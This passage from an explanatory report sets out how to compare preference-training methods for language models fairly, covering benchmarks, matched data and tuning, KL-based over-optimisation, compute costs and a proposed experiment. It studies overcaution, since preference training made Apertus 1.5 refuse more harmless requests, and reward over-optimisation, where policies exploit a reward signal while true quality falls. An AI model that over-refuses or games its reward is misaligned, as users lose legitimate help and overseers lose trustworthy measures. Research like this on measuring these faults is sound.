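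Arena is still active and does not use a fixed set of prompts, but some of its scores no longer come directly from people. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that its leaderboard for AI agents changed in October 2026, and a judge model now decides whether a failed command was the agent's mistake.

### Which scores can support which claims

Blind comparisons by people are the best evidence of chat quality, provided that researchers test the released version and report answer lengths. A length-controlled win rate is a reasonable substitute when comparing models trained on the same data with different losses, because any leakage from the labeller affects both. It is much weaker for comparing AI feedback with human feedback, where researchers need human raters or at least several judges unrelated to the labeller.

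IFEval and IFBench are better tests of **instruction-following** than AlpacaEval 2, although developers often describe AlpacaEval 2 as an instruction-following benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 relies on a judge model, and judge models are bad at detecting whether an answer obeys a precise instruction. When RewardBench 2 tested this, Claude Opus 4 picked the one answer out of four that met the constraint only 41.9% of the time. IFBench is the better test for models like Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, because their reinforcement learning used constraints like IFEval's. Neither IFEval nor IFBench measures the quality of the rest of the answer.

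The most reliable reasoning scores come from problems with checkable answers that appeared after the model's training data were collected. Researchers should sample several answers to each problem and apply the same format rules to every model. DPO can raise a model's chat win rate while its mathematics gets worse, so the win rate can't replace these scores.

Measuring safety takes at least two scores, one for refusing harmful requests and one for answering harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first. Tests with harmless requests showed how much more cautious preference training had made Apertus 1.5. General chat scores are poor evidence of safety. Feuer and colleagues found that the Arena-Hard judge gave most models nearly identical safety ratings, and Chatbot Arena's visitors often seem to have voted for toxic answers.

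## What must be held equal for a comparison at matched scale to be fair?

Even among models of similar size, the choice of pretrained model can affect scores far more than the choice of preference method. For the Apertus 1.5 report, Xu and colleagues tested six pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K. Scores ranged from 47.2% for Apertus 1.0 8B to 87.0% for Qwen 3.5 9B. Apertus 1.5 8B scored 66.2%, 19 points above its predecessor, after training on about 4 trillion more tokens with the same architecture. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, PPO outperformed DPO by an average of 0.7 points. Detecting a difference that small requires comparing models that share much more than a parameter count.

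### Same information or same cost

A researcher who wants to know which algorithm makes better use of the same information gives both the same prompts, answers and preference labels, and trains any reward model only on those labels. The amount of computation may differ. Ivison and colleagues' comparison has this form, as does that of Tang and colleagues, who deliberately did not consider how much computation each method used.

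A developer is more likely to ask which whole recipe produces the better model for the same cost. Each recipe can then use its own answers, judge and settings, but the cost must include data generation and labelling, tuning, failed runs and the final training run.

A comparison can hold either the number of labels or the money spent equal, and the two can favour different methods. Online DPO with a strong outside judge receives new labels at every step, so a lead over offline DPO may only show that more labels help. It could still be the better use of a given budget. The choice matters most when comparing human and AI feedback. At the prices Lambert gives, $10,000 buys at most 10,000 human comparisons or more than a million AI ones. An experiment with equal numbers of labels tests their quality, while one with equal spending gives the AI side at least a hundred times as many.

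### Starting model, prompts, labels and answers

Both methods should start from the same SFT checkpoint, because a method's gain depends on what the model can already do. Online DPO raised Apertus 1.5 8B's IFEval score by 5.9 points when it started from the SFT checkpoint (80.2 to 86.1), but by only 3.8 points when it started from the checkpoint after reinforcement learning (85.8 to 89.6). The source of the SFT answers matters too. Sharma and colleagues found that AI feedback looked much more useful when those answers came from a model weaker than the judge.

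If the prompts differ, a method can look good at a skill only because its training included more prompts for that skill. Filters can create such differences without anyone noticing. When the Apertus team removed overlong prompts and prompts that resembled test questions, this cut the whole set by 5.4% but the prompts with precise instructions by 12–19%. The online run's own length limit then removed another 3,210 prompts. It is safest to apply every filter first and then train all arms on the prompts that remain.

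The quality of the labels must also match, and the size of the labelling model is a poor measure of it. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* compared several sources of feedback for a single 1.3-billion-parameter policy. A 125-million-parameter model trained for the task sometimes gave more useful labels than a prompted GPT-4. If DPO and PPO use labels from different sources, any difference in results may come from the labels as well as the algorithms.

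It is easy to confuse the source of the answers with the source of the labels. Qwen3-235B judged the answers in Apertus 1.5's offline data and was also one of the 24 models that wrote them. It wrote 21.6% of the chosen answers, and Xu and colleagues accept that it may have favoured its own. Qwen models wrote 76% of the chosen answers, while three small models from other families wrote 73% of the rejected ones. The Qwen models made up half the pool, and they may well have been better, since they included several of its largest members. But a policy could also lower its DPO loss by learning to recognise Qwen's style.

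Differences in sampling settings may have widened the gap. Every model generated text at the same temperature, which controls randomness, but each used its own default rule for excluding unlikely tokens. This might explain why Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 1.8 out of 5 while a Qwen model with half a billion averaged 2.2. An experiment on where answers come from should use the same sampling settings for every model.

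### Answer length and evaluation

The length of a model's responses can change its score even when its knowledge stays the same. In one Apertus experiment, adding images and audio to the SFT data lowered the score on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, by 35.5 points. The model could still do the mathematics, since its GSM8K score rose slightly. But its median response on MGSM was four words, compared with 137 for the text-only model, so it was skipping the working.

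Preference training also changes the length of a model's answers, sometimes by a factor of two. Researchers should therefore report average length beside every score and give every arm of the comparison the same token limit in training and testing. In Apertus, answers could run to 4,096 tokens in the offline data but only 2,048 in the online run.

The evaluation needs the same prompts, answer-extraction rules and software for every model. The Apertus team found that its two programs for running models gave slightly different numerical results, so it never mixed them within one series of scores. For chat evaluations, the judges should be unrelated to the model that labelled the training data.

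### Tuning, checkpoints and seeds

Each method must be tuned equally well, and giving them all the same settings does not ensure this. On Apertus 1.0 8B, the best of 60 settings for ordinary DPO raised the average score by 4.1 points over SFT. The best of 16 for length-normalised DPO, with β = 25, raised it by 5.5. But six of those 16 gave no improvement, and none with a β of 2.5 or less gained more than 3.2 points. A researcher who had tried only the smaller values would have ranked ordinary DPO higher. Part of PPO's lead in Xu, Fu and colleagues' experiment may similarly be due to their narrow search for DPO settings.

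A method that gets more tuning attempts also has more chances of a lucky score. If all of a method's settings are equally good and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 60 runs will score about 1.2 points too high on average, and the best of four about 0.5. Each method should get the same number of attempts, and the winning settings should then be rerun with new seeds. The search has to be repeated at each model size, because the online settings that worked for Apertus at 8B damaged an older 70B model.

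A fair comparison uses the same rule to select checkpoints for every method. If one method peaks early and another late, comparing the final checkpoints understates how well the first can perform. Choosing each method's best checkpoint on the same tests used to report results inflates the scores of both, and inflates those of the noisier method more. Selecting on a separate validation set avoids this, provided that the validation measures the quality of generated answers. The DPO loss barely predicts that quality, so it is not an adequate substitute.

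Repeated runs show whether a gap is larger than chance, but only if changing the seed changes the order of the data, which it did not in Li's original runs. Repeated runs also cannot reveal an error that affects every run of one method. The Apertus team, for example, left a final stage of charter training out of its 70B model because it seemed to harm performance in mathematics. After the release, the team traced the harm to a tokenizer setting that differed between this stage and the DPO stage before it. With matching settings, training was stable and most scores hardly changed.

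### Comparing at equal KL divergence

A fair comparison must also account for how far each policy has moved from its reference model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this distance affects quality in RLHF. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model to label the data for a second reward model. Optimising too hard against the second model can lower the gold-standard score, an effect called over-optimisation.

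DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops falling once the chosen answer leads by a fixed margin. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When the KL penalty was weak, most of the 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of the data.

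They described the curve with a formula from Gao and colleagues:

R = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

R is the quality of the policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the peak is R = 0.74, at a KL divergence of about 55. R is 0.58 at a KL of 10 and 0.50 at a KL of 200. If one method stops at 10 and another at 200, the first looks better even though both follow the same curve and could reach the same peak. The formula fitted the win rates much better than a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this equation.

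Models trained with the same β can end up at different distances from the reference model. IPO generally stayed closer to it than the other losses at the same β, and the 1B models drifted much further than the larger ones. If a study fixes β while increasing model size, a difference in drift can therefore look like a change in the ranking of methods.

Direct methods over-optimise because the stored comparisons do little to constrain the probabilities of all other answers, as in Xu, Fu and colleagues' example with three answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) likewise suggests that offline methods underperform because they regularise the policy only on stored answers, which may no longer resemble the policy's own output.

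A fall in the probability of the chosen answers is not a reliable warning sign. The reference model has usually learned from those answers in SFT, so their probability tends to fall as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. In the Pythia experiments, the win rate rose at first as the chosen answers became less likely, and dropped only later.

To compare methods fairly, researchers can plot every checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the reference model, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline training. Online training kept its lead when they tested larger policies. The whole curve is more informative than a single point because the ranking of methods can depend on KL divergence. For example, adding a length penalty to DPO made the 2.8B Pythia model perform worse than it did with plain DPO, specifically at low KL.

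Matching methods on KL does not by itself make a comparison fair. KL adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.1 per token gives 20 for a 200-token answer and 50 for a 500-token one. A method that makes answers longer therefore reaches a given KL limit sooner, which is a reason to report KL per token as well. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling follow differently shaped curves, so the same KL does not necessarily mean the same degree of over-optimisation. KL also measures only how far the policy moved, so it does not account for the resources used to move it.

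### What the Apertus data cost

Apertus 1.5 gives enough detail to roughly estimate the compute this takes. For the offline dataset, 24 models answered 259,922 prompts, producing about 6.2 million answers. The 235B judge read each answer four times, once for each aspect. One online epoch of the 8B model used 242,688 prompts with 12 answers each, or about 2.9 million answers, and the 27B judge read each one once.

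The arithmetic a model does to read or write a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it uses for that token, called its active parameters. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. In the table, one unit of work is the arithmetic a model with a billion active parameters does to read or write a million answers. The estimate treats all answers as equally long and ignores the prompts. It also leaves out the arithmetic for writing answers with the largest model in the pool, for which the Apertus report lists no active parameter count.

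| | Offline dataset and one 8B run | One online 8B epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written | 6.2 million | 2.9 million |
| Judgements | 24.9 million | 2.9 million |
| Work: writing | 60 | 23 |
| Work: judging | 549 | 79 |
| Work: updating the policy | 16 | 16 |
| Total work | 625 | 118 |

For a single 8B run, the offline route takes about five times as much computation. Judging accounts for most of it, because the judge uses 22 billion parameters and processes each answer four times, while the average answer came from a much smaller model.

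Offline training takes more work than online training for a single run, but less if the dataset is reused enough times. Making the dataset takes 609 units of work, and each offline run then takes 16, compared with 118 for each online run, so the two routes are level after about six runs. The Apertus team tried 60 settings for ordinary DPO, and over that many runs the online route would have taken 4.5 times as much work. The team also published its preference pairs, so anyone who downloads them can train an 8B model offline with about a seventh of the work of an online epoch.

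The choice of judge and generators moves the break-even point:

| Change to the recipe | When offline training becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| As built, 8B policy | After about six runs |
| As built, 70B policy with 8 online answers per prompt | From the fourth run |
| Offline answers judged once by the 27B model, 8B policy | From the third run |
| Answers from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B with no judge, 8B policy | From the first run |

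The last row follows the Delta Learning recipe from Olmo 3. It would take about a fifth of the work of the online epoch even if the developer used the data only once. Researchers comparing offline and online training therefore cannot assume that either takes a typical amount of work.

Measuring machine time instead of arithmetic would give somewhat different ratios. Judging makes up two-thirds of the estimated work in the online epoch, but only 8 of the 24 machines ran the judge. Writing an answer token by token uses the hardware less efficiently than reading it all at once. Since nearly 90% of the offline route's work is judging, its disadvantage for a single run is probably smaller in machine-hours than in arithmetic. The online epoch took less than 12 hours on 24 machines, or under 288 machine-hours.

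These costs change how a developer should read the benchmark results. Online DPO led by 0.6 points on the development tests at the intermediate 8B checkpoint. It was the better and cheaper recipe for one training run, but the same lead comes at several times the cost for a laboratory planning dozens of runs.

The size of the budget can matter as much as whether both methods get the same one. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), a study of protein structure models, gave online and offline DPO equal numbers of scored samples. The two performed almost equally with 100 samples, but online DPO was well ahead with 500. With 1,000, it averaged 0.71 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Testing only the smallest budget would have missed this difference, though the result comes from one protein and may not carry over to chat.

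### An example with matched GPU hours

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further than most studies in matching the resources each method used. Nash methods look for a policy that no other policy can beat on average, because people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a single scale of quality cannot represent. The paper compared its own Nash method, DENPO, with an earlier one called INPO and with XPO, a version of online DPO that encourages the policy to try unfamiliar answers.

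INPO, XPO and DENPO all started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts in each of three rounds, with feedback from the same reward model. They still used very different amounts of compute. A round took 7.2 GPU hours for INPO, 12.5 for XPO and 15.9 for DENPO, which trains a second policy to find weaknesses in the first. The comparison also depends on how compute is measured, because DENPO processed fewer tokens per round than XPO (68 million against 100 million) but needed more GPU time.

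To match the hours, they continued one INPO run for three more rounds. The scores below come from single runs. AlpacaEval 2 appears with two judges:

| Model | GPU hours | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENPO, round 3 | 47.9 | 57.9 | 46.5 | 54.0 |
| INPO, round 6 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 33.8 |
| INPO, best earlier round | Under 45.9 | 54.0 | 45.2 | 51.8 |

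Nan and colleagues report that, with equal compute, DENPO leads INPO by 12 points when GPT-4o mini is the judge. But the extra training rounds had made INPO worse, and DENPO leads INPO's best earlier checkpoint by less than 4 points. The smaller gap is the fairer estimate, because a developer with 48 GPU hours would not keep training a model that was getting worse.

Even that gap is uncertain. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, it is 1.2 points, less than DENPO's standard deviation of 1.5 across three runs. A wider search over step sizes might also have changed the gap. Each Nash method was tuned over four step sizes. On average, INPO did best with the smallest, so an even smaller one might have made better use of six rounds. DENPO might have improved with a wider search too, since it did best with the largest.

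### A decisive experiment

No published comparison holds all of these conditions equal while changing both the source of feedback and the training method. An experiment that did could start from the SFT checkpoints of Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B and Apertus 1.5 at 8B and 70B. The data and code for both families are public, and using two families would show whether a change with model size appears in both or only one.

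Each SFT model would write two answers to the same 20,000 prompts, covering chat, instructions, mathematics, code and safety. People would label every pair, and so would a judge model from an unrelated family. The human labels would cost at least $80,000 at $1 a comparison, and ten times that at $10. For each set of labels, the researchers would train one reward model from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, since reward models from another family can work badly with PPO. They would then train five versions of the policy:

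| Version | Answers used in training | What ranks or scores them | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Chosen answers from the labelled pairs | Original labels | Imitation |
| Offline DPO | Labelled pairs | Original labels | DPO loss |
| Offline DPO with a reward model | New answers from the starting model | Reward model | DPO loss |
| Online DPO | New answers from the current policy | Reward model | DPO loss |
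| GRPO | New answers from the current policy | Reward model | Reinforcement learning |

Comparing neighbouring rows isolates the effect of one step at a time. The gap between SFT and offline DPO measures the value of the rejected answers. The third row adds the reward model's judgements of new answers, and the fourth keeps those answers up to date. If online DPO and GRPO tie, up-to-date answers matter more than reinforcement learning. Comparing the two sets of labels within each row shows whether human labels or the judge model's labels trained the better policy, and comparing the rows shows whether that result depends on the method.

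Every version would get 12 tuning runs at each model size, with a validation set used to choose the settings and the checkpoint. The best settings would then be rerun with new seeds. In Li's corrected DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With that much variation, seven runs per version give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point between two versions. Three runs, which may be all the budget allows at 32B and 70B, can reliably detect only differences of nearly 2 points or more. Chat scores vary more, so detecting a difference in them would take more runs or a larger effect.

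The researchers would save ten checkpoints from each run and record KL divergence, answer length and variety at each. Blind human raters would compare the chat answers, and several judge models would score them too, to show how far the models' judgements differ from people's. Programs would mark answers to new mathematics and coding problems and to instructions with unfamiliar constraints. For safety, the researchers would score refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones separately. They should name their main measure and planned comparisons before training starts, because with ten versions and a dozen tests, one version could easily look best by chance.

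A second phase would hold cost equal instead. Each recipe would have the same budget for labels, generation, tuning and training, and its developers could spend it as they liked. Those using offline DPO could buy more preference pairs, while the human-feedback versions would have fewer labels than the AI-feedback ones. Running this phase at three budgets, each ten times the last, would show whether the best recipe for a small university group is also the best for a large company. The accounts should show each dataset's cost both charged in full to one model and divided among ten, so that developers can use the figure that fits their case.
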